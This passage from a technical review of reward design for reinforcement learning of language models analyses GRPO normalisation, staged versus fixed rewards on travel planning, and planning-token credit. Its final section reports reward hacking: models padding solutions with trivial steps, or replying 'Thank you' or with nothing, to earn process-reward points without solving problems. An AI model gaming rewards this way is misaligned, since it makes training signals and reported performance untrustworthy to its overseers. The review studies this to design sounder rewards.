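| Full reward | 66.35% |
| One overall quality score instead of step labels | 63.98% |
| Without the length factor κ | 63.33% |
| Without the penalties Φ | 60.86% |
| Without the share of useful steps S | 58.81% |

Mixing both stages' rewards from the start reached 60.98%.

One likely reason is that a correct but untidy solution can score below its group's average. Suppose four tidy correct rollouts earn 0.7, an untidy correct one earns 0.2 and three wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.375, so training makes the untidy correct solution less likely. Zhang and colleagues' reward gives every correct answer at least 0.8, which would avoid the problem in this example.

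The second stage may also have narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. On the first of the two AIME 2025 papers, which has 15 problems, the model solved 14 within 128 attempts after the first stage and 12 after the second. The model trained with GRPO solved 13.

### How GRPO erases the weights

Su and colleagues made formatting worth 0.1 and a right answer worth 1, so that formatting would matter less. GRPO doesn't always keep that proportion, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question have wrong answers but earn 1.0 for readable tool calls. Seven also follow the format and score 1.1, and one leaves out a tag and stays at 1.0. The mean is 1.0875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the rollout with the missing tag gets an advantage of about −2.6.

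| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Seven well formatted, one badly formatted, all wrong | 1.1 and 1.0 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Seven right, one wrong, all well formatted | 2.1 and 1.1 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

The missing tag gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. Any positive formatting weight would give almost the same result, because the weight cancels in the division, as the weight of a fading bonus does on unsolved problems.

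If one of the seven well-formatted rollouts were correct, the difference in advantage due to format would again be small compared with the difference due to correctness. The correct answer would get +2.63, the wrong answers in the right format −0.33 and the badly formatted one −0.63.

This amplification helps a layered reward work, because a model that can't yet answer correctly gets full-strength updates on the level it can learn. But it is a drawback on problems the model never solves, where each occasional formatting mistake causes a large update, however well the model has learned the format.

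*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that a small reward can make training collapse this way. In some experiments, agents in the household simulation ALFWorld earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a small reward based on how well they predicted what they would see next. All eleven runs that kept this reward with standard normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, predictions became almost perfect while success fell to about zero. The outcome was the same whether the prediction reward had a weight of 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those without the extra reward. This reward had no levels, but the same arithmetic applies to layered rewards when every rollout in a group fails.

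The division is especially risky when the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division helps when differences in reward are reliable, but turns tiny random differences into large advantages when scores are close together. A judge's scores for eight similar answers could easily be that close.

### Remedies and their costs

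The simplest remedy is to drop the division. In the example above, the badly formatted rollout then gets an advantage of −0.0875 and the wrong answer in the second group gets −0.875, which is the intended ratio. However, the signal for a minor requirement may then be too weak for the model to learn it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, none of the model's outputs followed the format, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

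GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, takes a weighted sum of the results, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. In the group of eight wrong answers, the answer reward contributes nothing, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks the format advantages to +0.04 and −0.26 before the batch normalisation. In the tool-calling test, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting to 80.7%.

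The weights have to be applied after the normalisation. If a developer leaves the 0.1 inside the format reward, normalisation removes it in every group, including those with correct answers, where GRPO would have kept it. The final step, normalising the batch, can also bring back part of the problem, because it makes the small formatting advantages large again if most groups in the batch differ only in formatting.

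A third remedy is to give the easier reward only when the model has earned the harder one. *GDPO* tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour, because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a clear effect. The table shows accuracy on AIME and the share of answers over the limit.

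| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| For correct short answers only | 53.3%, 29.2% over | 57.7%, 12.3% over |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Only the gate combined with GDPO improved its accuracy, but it also produced more long answers than GDPO without the gate. The gate suits length rewards better than format rewards. If formatting counted only when the answer was right, a group of eight wrong answers would produce no harmful update, but a model that never answered correctly would also get no reward for correct formatting.

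### Extra credit for planning

Levels of text need a different mechanism, because a plan and a calculation in the same rollout normally receive the same advantage. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates planning tokens from execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". Execution tokens are all the rest, mostly calculations and routine wording. To find planning phrases automatically, the researchers grouped three- to five-word sequences from successful solutions by meaning and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

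In one study, eight language and vision-language models went through two overlapping phases during training. Early on, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied while solutions grew longer and accuracy rose. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent. If this account is right, models already move from procedure to planning under an ordinary outcome reward, without a gate or a schedule. The evidence is correlational, though, so it doesn't show that more varied planning caused the higher accuracy.

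Their method, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), changes the advantage A of planning tokens to

A + 0.2 |A|

and leaves other tokens alone. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, planning tokens get +1.2. In a failed one with −1, they get −0.8. The paper describes this as concentrating the updates on planning, but in failed rollouts the updates to planning tokens become smaller. Concentration would mean −1.2. Since the advantages in a group average zero, a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad solutions still becomes more likely. HICRA therefore works partly as a bonus for planning phrases, whether or not they help.

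The table gives accuracy under GRPO and then HICRA.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5%, 73.1% | 60.0%, 65.1% | 96.2%, 97.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9%, 31.0% | 23.8%, 27.6% | 83.0%, 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3%, 18.8% | 11.4%, 14.8% | 77.6%, 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9%, 8.3% | 0.5%, 0.8% | 53.0%, 54.8% |

The gains were fairly consistent for the Qwen models and mixed for Llama, which also lost 1.4 points on another benchmark. ORZ, a rival training recipe that doesn't single out planning tokens, has exactly the same scores as HICRA on four of six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B. That may be an error in the table, but if it isn't, singling out planning tokens is not necessary for gains of this size.

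Encouraging variety with an entropy bonus for all tokens worked less well, leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 57.4% on MATH-500, 20 points below GRPO. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. SHAPE gives high-entropy tokens a larger share of the credit, so it probably favours mostly different parts of a solution from HICRA. The main experiments don't test HICRA with randomly chosen tokens boosted instead, which would show how much the choice of planning phrases matters.

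### A theory of nested rewards

Nishikawa and Suzuki studied how fast a model can climb a reward with infinitely many levels. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where responses with the same opening lie close together. A first component of the reward covers the whole space. Around its highest point is a small cell, and a second component adds to the reward only inside that cell. The second component's highest point has a smaller cell around it, where a third begins, and so on:

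f(y) = c₁h₁(y) + c₂h₂(y) + c₃h₃(y) + …

The term h_i is zero outside the cell that the previous level unlocked. The weight c_i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > 1, so deeper levels count for less. In a proof, the first level might be choosing the right theorem and the second finding the transformation needed to apply it.

If each cell takes up a quarter of the one before, a random response reaches the sixth level about once in 1,000 tries and the eleventh about once in a million. A learner that keeps sampling from the untrained model therefore almost never reaches the deeper levels. Sampling from the model as it improves soon reaches the next level, because the responses mostly fall inside the cells already found.

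The cost of climbing follows from the weights. With γ = 2, level i is worth about 1/i², and detecting a difference that small takes about i⁴ scored responses. The first H levels therefore take about H⁵ responses in total, and the levels still out of reach are worth about 1/H. Halving the gap to the best possible reward takes 32 times as many responses. In general, after n scored responses the gap shrinks in proportion to

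n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1))

if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. For a fixed number of problems this rate is minimax optimal, which means that no algorithm can guarantee a better one in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner samples only from the starting model, the gap shrinks as a power of the logarithm of n. With γ = 2, halving it then means roughly squaring the number of responses, for example from a thousand to a million.

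The theorem compares two ways of sampling under the same nested reward, not nested rewards with sparse or scheduled ones. The algorithm that achieves the rate also follows a schedule, going one step deeper into the responses each round. In the theorem's setting, the learner can also query the average reward of any unfinished response, which in practice would require many continuations or a good process reward model. Errors in these scores are random and average out, unlike errors a model learns to exploit.

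Several other assumptions may not hold for real reasoning. The theory requires the reward to change smoothly between similar responses, but one wrong sign can ruin a proof. Every level must also offer a way forward worth more than any gain from improving on earlier levels, which rules out promising starts that lead to dead ends. The theory assumes that each problem has a single best path, but many mathematical problems have several good solutions. It also assumes that the starting model chooses at random, while a pretrained model already favours sensible steps and might reach deep levels far more often than the theory allows. Finally, Nishikawa and Suzuki assume that training finds the best fit to the data every time. They have not yet tested the algorithm in experiments.

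## Staged against fixed rewards in controlled comparisons

Few of the staged methods described so far were compared with the most important control, a run that keeps the early reward throughout. *ExpRL* beat an outcome reward, for example, but we can't tell from its experiments whether switching rewards helped. Two studies of travel planning tested schedules more directly, with conflicting results. In one, the schedule ranked first for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but last at 7 billion. In the other, it scored below a fixed dense reward at 8 billion and slightly above it at 32 billion. Most of these differences could be due to chance, so neither study is strong evidence that a schedule is better than a well-chosen fixed reward.

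### Scoring a travel plan

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which a model plans a trip of three, five or seven days. The model uses six tools to search about four million records of flights, restaurants, hotels and other travel data. Its plan must follow eight commonsense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, and meet the user's explicit demands, such as a budget or a ban on flights. The benchmark has 45 requests for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4 met every requirement on only 0.6% of the test requests.

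A program checks the finished plan. For each kind of requirement, the micro score is the share the plan meets, and the macro score is 1 only if it meets them all. The plan succeeds if both macro scores are 1. These checks can produce three rewards:

- The dense sum adds the two micro scores, the two macro scores and success.
- The semi-sparse reward drops the micro scores.
- The success-only reward gives 1 for a successful plan and 0 otherwise.

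The table scores three invented plans for a request with four explicit demands.

| Plan | Dense sum | Semi-sparse | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks two commonsense rules and two demands | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one demand | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks nothing | 5 | 3 | 1 |

"Dense" here means graded, with one score for the whole plan.

### Four rewards at three model sizes

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these three rewards with a schedule that moves from one to the next. The researchers fine-tuned each Qwen2.5 model on 1,198 successful plans from a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight rollouts per request and five passes through the data, or about 155 updates. The schedule used the dense sum for two passes, the semi-sparse reward for two and the success-only reward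 for the last. All four setups used the same data, starting models and other settings.

The table gives the percentage of test requests for which the plan succeeded.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense sum | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Schedule | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

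Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance, while a 7-billion-parameter model can use the dense sum directly.

The success-only reward did surprisingly well for a task this hard, probably because the models had already been fine-tuned. If they succeeded about as often on the training requests as on the test, up to 44% of groups at 1.5B, 65% at 3B and 83% at 7B would have contained both successes and failures. The real shares were probably lower, because some requests are much harder than others, but the reward still provided a training signal in many groups.

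### How much could be chance

With 1,000 test requests, the choice of requests alone gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two rates a standard error of about 2.2 points. The table shows the schedule's lead over two of the fixed rewards, with 95% intervals calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Lead over dense sum | Lead over success only |
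|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +1.8 (−2.4 to +6.0) | +1.1 (−3.1 to +5.3) |
| 3B | +2.9 (−1.5 to +7.3) | +3.3 (−1.1 to +7.7) |
| 7B | −5.8 (−10.1 to −1.5) | −3.9 (−8.2 to +0.4) |

Both leads at the smaller sizes are within the noise. The 7B deficit against the dense sum is not, with a p-value of about 0.008. But the study allows nine comparisons between the schedule and a fixed reward, and a standard correction for that many raises the p-value to about 0.07. (The intervals treat the results as independent. All the models planned the same trips, so a request-by-request comparison would probably be more precise.)

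These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Wu and colleagues give one result for each combination of reward and model size and mention no repeats, so the table appears to come from twelve runs. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its success rate on the 180 validation requests, where a rate near 60% has a standard error of 3.7 points. This selection adds more noise, and the checkpoint chosen for the schedule could come from before the final stage.

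Comparing rewards with a single run each can produce a false ranking. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with three fixed rewards, using three random seeds for each. After equal training, the reward that credited only exact answers came last with every seed. The other two gave credit for partly matching answers, and which one did better depended on the seed.

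Other choices in the travel study had larger effects than the schedule. At 1.5B, replacing GRPO with *DAPO* raised success under the fixed semi-sparse reward from 30.1% to 36.9%. ARPO, an algorithm that samples extra branches where the model is uncertain, reached 37.5%. Both beat the schedule's 34.9% under GRPO, but used 12% to 19% more GPU time than GRPO with the same reward. The mix of problems had an even larger effect: at 3B, the schedule reached 49.9% with a mix of easy, medium and hard requests, but 25.9% with hard ones alone.

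### Different winners on other tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested the travel models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense sum | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
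| Schedule | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

The schedule was the worst reward at 1.5B and the best at 3B. At 7B it scored 4.4 points higher than the dense sum, though it had scored 5.8 points lower on travel planning. The choice of reward might therefore depend on whether a developer wants a generally useful agent or only needs travel plans. The semi-sparse reward was the safest choice on these questions, ranking first at 1.5B and 7B and second at 3B.

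The authors attribute the dense sum's poor result at 7B to overfitting to the travel task. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the success-only reward also lowered accuracy at 7B, and the dense sum did better than the success-only reward at 1.5B. Each reward was run only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

### Five runs per reward in Planner-R1

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, had already tested almost the same rewards on the same benchmark, with five runs for each. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters without first fine-tuning them on successful plans. They merged the official training and validation requests and used 180 of them for training. Each run lasted 500 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per request. Their rewards added a check that gave a plan nothing unless it followed the required data format.

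The 8B schedule used the dense sum for 100 steps, the semi-sparse reward for 300 and success only for 100. The 32B schedule used the dense sum for only 50 steps, because the larger model did well even with the success-only reward. The table gives average success on the 1,000 test requests, with 95% intervals across runs.

| Reward | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense sum | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
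| Semi-sparse | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Success only | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Schedule | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

Training at 8B required partial credit. All five runs with the success-only reward collapsed, as did three of the five with the semi-sparse reward. At 32B, every reward worked and the differences between them were not significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that shaping helps smaller models most and that the curriculum had no significant benefit.

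That conclusion is slightly too favorable to the schedule at 8B and perhaps too unfavorable at 32B. At 8B, the schedule trailed the dense sum by 12.8 points (95% interval for the deficit roughly 0.4 to 25). At 32B, it led by 4.7 points, but the interval runs from a deficit of about 4 to a lead of about 13, so the five runs can't rule out a useful gain.

The spread between runs also indicates how far to trust single runs. The interval for the dense sum at 8B implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the intervals at 32B imply 5.6 to 11.4 points. In one long 32B run, success fell from 44% to 26% and then rose to 51%. If the 7B runs in the later study had a standard deviation of even 3.5 points, two runs with equally good rewards would differ by 5.8 points or more about a quarter of the time. Starting from fine-tuned models may have made those runs steadier, but only repeated runs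 could confirm this.

### Model size and starting ability

Model size alone doesn't explain the results well. The schedule's lead over the dense sum was +1.8 points at 1.5B, +2.9 at 3B, −5.8 at 7B, −12.8 at 8B and +4.7 at 32B. The lead doesn't shrink steadily with size, as it should if small models needed staging and large ones didn't. Small models also don't seem to need a schedule to benefit from partial credit, since a fixed step reward worked well on the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

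A model's success rate before training is a better guide to whether it needs partial credit. The 7B model started at 19.7% and learned from the success-only reward, while Qwen3-8B started at 0% and learned nothing from it. Qwen3-32B started at 0.6%, so fewer than 5% of its groups would have contained a success at first, but this was enough to get training started. The difference between the 7B and 8B models is probably due more to the earlier fine-tuning than to the extra billion parameters, although the two models also come from different generations.

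Starting ability is less helpful for predicting whether the reward should change later. Many explanations would fit five noisy differences. For example, the 8B model may have left the dense sum too soon, while the 1.5B and 3B models switched at about the right time and the 7B model didn't need a switch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 7B model could use fine-grained feedback directly. This would explain why a schedule didn't help, but not why it lowered the model's score by nearly six points.

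A possible cause is that the schedule withdrew partial credit for requests the 7B model still couldn't solve. Under the schedule, the model's plans met all the user's explicit demands 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% under the dense sum. But the model that never received partial credit reached 64.0%, so losing partial credit can't be the whole explanation.

### The timing of the switch

A weakness of the 8B schedule in *Planner-R1* was that it switched after 100 steps to a reward that made most runs collapse when used alone, even though the dense sum was still useful. Success under the dense sum averaged 39.9% after 500 steps and peaked at 56.4% in runs of up to 3,000 steps. A later switch might have worked much better.

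*DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) tested reward timing more directly on programming tasks. Its reward combines correct syntax, successful execution, the share of tests passed and similarity to a reference program. The schedule shifts emphasis from syntax to execution and then to tests and similarity, but the share of tests passed keeps its full weight throughout. Training moves to the next stage when a statistical test twice finds no upward trend in recent validation scores, starting from the best checkpoint of the stage just finished.

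With three seeds per condition, DHRCL's schedule did better than preset switching times and better than a fixed sum of the same rewards. This is the most favourable evidence for staging from a matched comparison. DHRCL also beat VeRPO, a rival method with a dense reward, by 1.3 points at 4B, 1.1 at 8B and 0.7 at 14B. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, so these results don't establish that the advantage shrinks with size. VeRPO also lacks DHRCL's way of dividing credit between tokens, so the schedule may not account for the whole gap.

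The speed of the change may matter too. In *ToolRL* (2025), changing the reward scale abruptly, in two stages, lowered a tool-using model's performance, while changing it gradually could improve it. With robots, an instant change worked almost as well as a slow one, so the effect probably depends on how much the rewards have in common.

### The quality of the dense reward

A schedule helps less when the dense reward is already good. In *TravelPlanner*, a program checks the partial scores, and the sum includes success. In the invented example, meeting the last demand raises the dense sum from 2.75 to 5, so a model trained on this reward throughout still has a strong incentive to meet every demand.

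Zhu and colleagues say that all their reward weights have the same optimal policy, but this holds only for a model that can satisfy every request. For other models, the extra points can favour an approach that succeeds less often, as with a constant bonus for tool calls in SPEAR. A final stage that rewards only success could correct this.

Learned rewards give a stronger reason to switch. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for household tasks and online shopping with a learned step reward and an outcome reward. It repeatedly trained a temporary copy of the agent on the dense reward for three steps, rather than switching rewards once. It then rescored the copy's attempts by outcome and mixed the best into the main agent's training, so the main agent never trained on the dense reward directly.

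Success rose in all twelve comparisons, which covered three algorithms, two tasks and two model sizes. The average gain was 6.9 points at 1.5B and 3.2 at 7B, although the gain was larger at 7B for two of the six pairings of algorithm and task. In the shopping task, training on the dense reward alone first raised success and then lowered it, so using that reward only for exploration made sense.

The comparison counted the main agent's updates but not the equally numerous updates to the temporary copies. A control gave those copies the outcome reward instead. With this change, the 1.5B model's success rate on the shopping task was 64.1%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary GRPO and 70.6% for the full method. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, though the 6.5-point difference between the full method and the control is uncertain with three seeds.

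### Equal updates and equal effort

In the travel studies, the staged and fixed rewards used the same checks, so staging added almost no computation. Comparing methods after the same number of updates is therefore fairer here than it is for rewards that require sampled continuations. Even so, the method that leads at that point may only have learned faster.

Singh and colleagues selected training problems that a small model was predicted to solve about half the time. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.9 points over ordinary GRPO, but the lead shrank to 0.5 points when training lasted twice as long. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO had about the same effect as selecting problems. A reward schedule's early lead over a fixed reward could have similar causes, especially if its developers tuned the switching times more carefully than the fixed reward's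 settings.

### A comparison that would decide it

To separate the effects of model size and starting ability, researchers could take several sizes from one model family and fine-tune versions of each to start at about 1% and 15% success. They would then train every version with each of five rewards: the dense sum, success only, a schedule that switches at preset points, one that switches when progress stops, and a constant mixture.

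Neither travel study compares its schedule with a constant mixture of the same rewards. In Wu and colleagues' schedule, the micro scores count during 40% of training, the macro scores during 80% and success throughout. A fixed reward with weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1 would give each part the same average weight as the schedule does. If the schedule did no better than this mixture, its benefit would come from the balance of rewards and not from their order.

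Each reward would need the same budget for tuning its learning rate and any switching times. The main runs would then use new seeds and continue until success levelled off, with results compared at equal generated tokens and at equal GPU time. The researchers should decide in advance which checkpoint to test, to avoid picking a lucky one. They should also test the models on other tasks, since different rewards looked best in the travel and question-answering results.

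The main obstacle to a controlled comparison is the number of runs it needs. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 22 runs per reward. At the GPU times in the Wu study, comparing two rewards would take about 7,200 GPU-hours at 1.5B and 16,200 at 7B. Using the same seeds for both rewards could reduce the number of runs, and a 6-point difference would need about a quarter as many.

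If the schedule helped versions that start at a 1% success rate but not those that start at 15%, regardless of size, starting ability would be the deciding factor. If it helped small models but not large ones with the same starting success rate, the claim about size would hold. If the lead disappeared with longer training, staging would save time without producing a better model.

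## How models exploit intermediate rewards

Intermediate rewards raise a safety problem as well as a question about accuracy, because the model can earn every added reward term without doing the task. The bicycle agent collected points by riding in circles, and R-AIRL's learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they leave fewer ways to score. A developer who still wants finer feedback can fade out the exploitable term, give it only for correct answers, or use it only to prepare the model for an outcome reward. Each of these helps, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't eliminate the problem.

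### Padding solutions with trivial steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented an early case in mathematics. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%.

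The model had learned to pad its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji. On one question, about the tenth term of a sequence, a solution scored 146 points, which takes more than 140 steps. Its opening steps, such as "Understand pattern", scored above 0.9 each, and six trivial steps at 0.9 earn 5.4 points, more than a correct answer. Later steps were plainly meaningless and scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but even these scores added to the total.

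Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(r_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.3 gets −0.6, so adding steps can never increase the total reward.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, r_k − r_{k+1}, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns only the outcome reward. From any earlier step onward, the step rewards add up to r_k however many steps follow, so the model can't increase this total by adding steps. The sum telescopes as in potential-based shaping, but Delta doesn't share that method's guarantee of preserving the best policy, because the remaining term is the score of the step the model is choosing. The model still has an incentive to prefer easy steps, since one that scores 0.98 leads to a higher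 total than a hard, necessary one that scores 0.6.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.6% |
| Answer and step scores, first pass | 11.2% |
| Answer and normalised step scores, second pass | 29.7% |
| Answer and normalised step scores, fifth pass | 12.4% |
| Answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but together they beat the answer-only reward by less than a point. A fixed penalty per step failed in a separate test, where some artificially padded solutions still scored higher than the correct original, presumably because the penalty was smaller than the score of a trivial step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies.

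### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Jie Cheng and colleagues introduced PURE, a method that values a solution by its worst step. The table compares the two rules on four invented rollouts.

| Rollout | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Solution with a sign error | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.8, −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
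| Ten steps of planning, no solution | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| One polite remark, no solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model maximizes it by planning forever. Using the minimum step score instead removes the benefit of length, but planning without solving still scores higher than the correct solution, because it contains no difficult step that might get a low score.

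The rules also divide credit differently within a rollout. In the solution with the sign error, the scores from the first step onward sum to +1.2, so training can reinforce the opening of a failed attempt. PURE assigns −0.8 to every step up to and including the error, and zero to later steps. It does this without changing the rest of the training code by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and then summing the results as usual. The weights sum to one, and the sign error gets more than 99% of the weight in this example.

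With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum score worked much better. The table gives average accuracy at the best checkpoint. For the last column, the model also received an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Outcome reward only | Step scores and some outcomes |
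|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as checking every answer, and runs that used them reached the same accuracy in around 30% as many training steps. The mixture's 53.3% depends heavily on one small test, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead was less than one point.

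The minimum delayed the hacking but didn't end it. At about step 270 of the run on step scores alone, the reward kept rising while correct answers dropped sharply. The model had started replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or giving an empty reply. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right, so its scores couldn't take into account that no solution would follow. The replies resemble the last row of the invented table, where the only step is harmless. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment.

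Another exploit appeared when the researchers changed the advantage calculation to subtract an average score for every step. Solutions with more steps lost more, so the model learned to write everything as one enormous step.

### Proxy rewards for repairing database queries

Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three intermediate rewards in *BIRD-RL* and decided against using them. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair faulty code in SQL, the standard language for databases. They first trained it to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on single replies, and finally trained it to work over several turns with a live database. In the last stage, the reward was the share of tests that the repair passed.

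The three alternatives added up to 0.2 for a repair that passed no tests:

- Partial correctness gave 0.1 if the code ran, and up to 0.1 for using the same tables and columns as the correct solution.
- A judge, which was a strong language model, gave up to 0.2 for the quality of the process and the repair.
- A rubric gave 0.1 if the code ran, and up to 0.1 for the share of known bugs that the model identified in its reasoning.

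| Reward in the last stage | Success on 500 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 44.4% |
| Tests and partial correctness | 42.8% |
| Tests and rubric | 42.0% |
| Tests and judge | 41.4% |
| No last stage | 40.6% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which the model learned to produce plausible syntax and favourable-looking steps instead of working repairs. This explanation is reasonable, but they infer it from the success rates. More direct evidence would show failed repairs earning more proxy points as training went on. The differences are also small. The gap for partial correctness is 8 problems out of 500, and each success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The five trials behind each figure seem to repeat only the test, not the training.

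Keeping the proxy rewards small may not have done much to prevent exploitation. The last stage used four rollouts per problem. If each rollout has a 10% chance of passing any test, all four fail 66% of the time. In those groups, standard GRPO's normalization cancels the proxy's small weight, as it does a fading bonus's weight on unsolved problems. Giving the proxy reward only to failed rollouts therefore gave it the most influence in groups where no rollout passed a test.

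The researchers rewarded only execution, but they still gave partial credit. A repair that passes two of four tests earns 0.5. They rejected credit for features that merely tend to accompany a good repair. Their model also started the last stage with a success rate of about 40%, so it needed less help than a model that almost always fails.

The rubric and the judge both scored the model's process. Another risk of doing so is that strong pressure on written reasoning can make it a less faithful record of a model's aims, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey.

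### Fading the exploitable term

Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *ET-Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and a code interpreter while avoiding unnecessary calls. They multiplied the reward for correctness by one factor for the number of tool calls and another for the length of the reasoning. The factor for tool calls is

1 / (1 + exp(σ(v − v̄)))

where v is the number of calls in the rollout and v̄ is the group's average. The constant σ sets the strength of the pressure, and the researchers lowered it in each round of training.

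Suppose the average is three calls. A quick approach makes one call and is right 40% of the time, while a careful one makes five calls and is right 80% of the time. The table omits the length factor.

| Strength | Factor for one call | Factor for five calls | Average reward, quick | Average reward, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

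At full strength the reward favours the quick approach, and at the lower strength it favours the careful one.

When Chen and colleagues kept σ constant instead of fading it, average correctness fell from 60.1% to 48.1%. On questions that depend on searching, it fell from 51.5% to 33.9%, while correctness per tool call rose. They regard this as a sign of reward hacking. But fading σ also weakens the average pressure, and they didn't test a constant low value, so the improvement may come from the weaker pressure rather than the fading itself.

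A bonus also has to fade before exploitation does serious damage. In *Stop Summation*, summed scores ruined training by step 25, when a bonus that fades over 200 steps would still have had most of its weight. Fading can limit how long a model exploits a reward, but it offers little protection while the reward is strong.

### Paying only for correct answers

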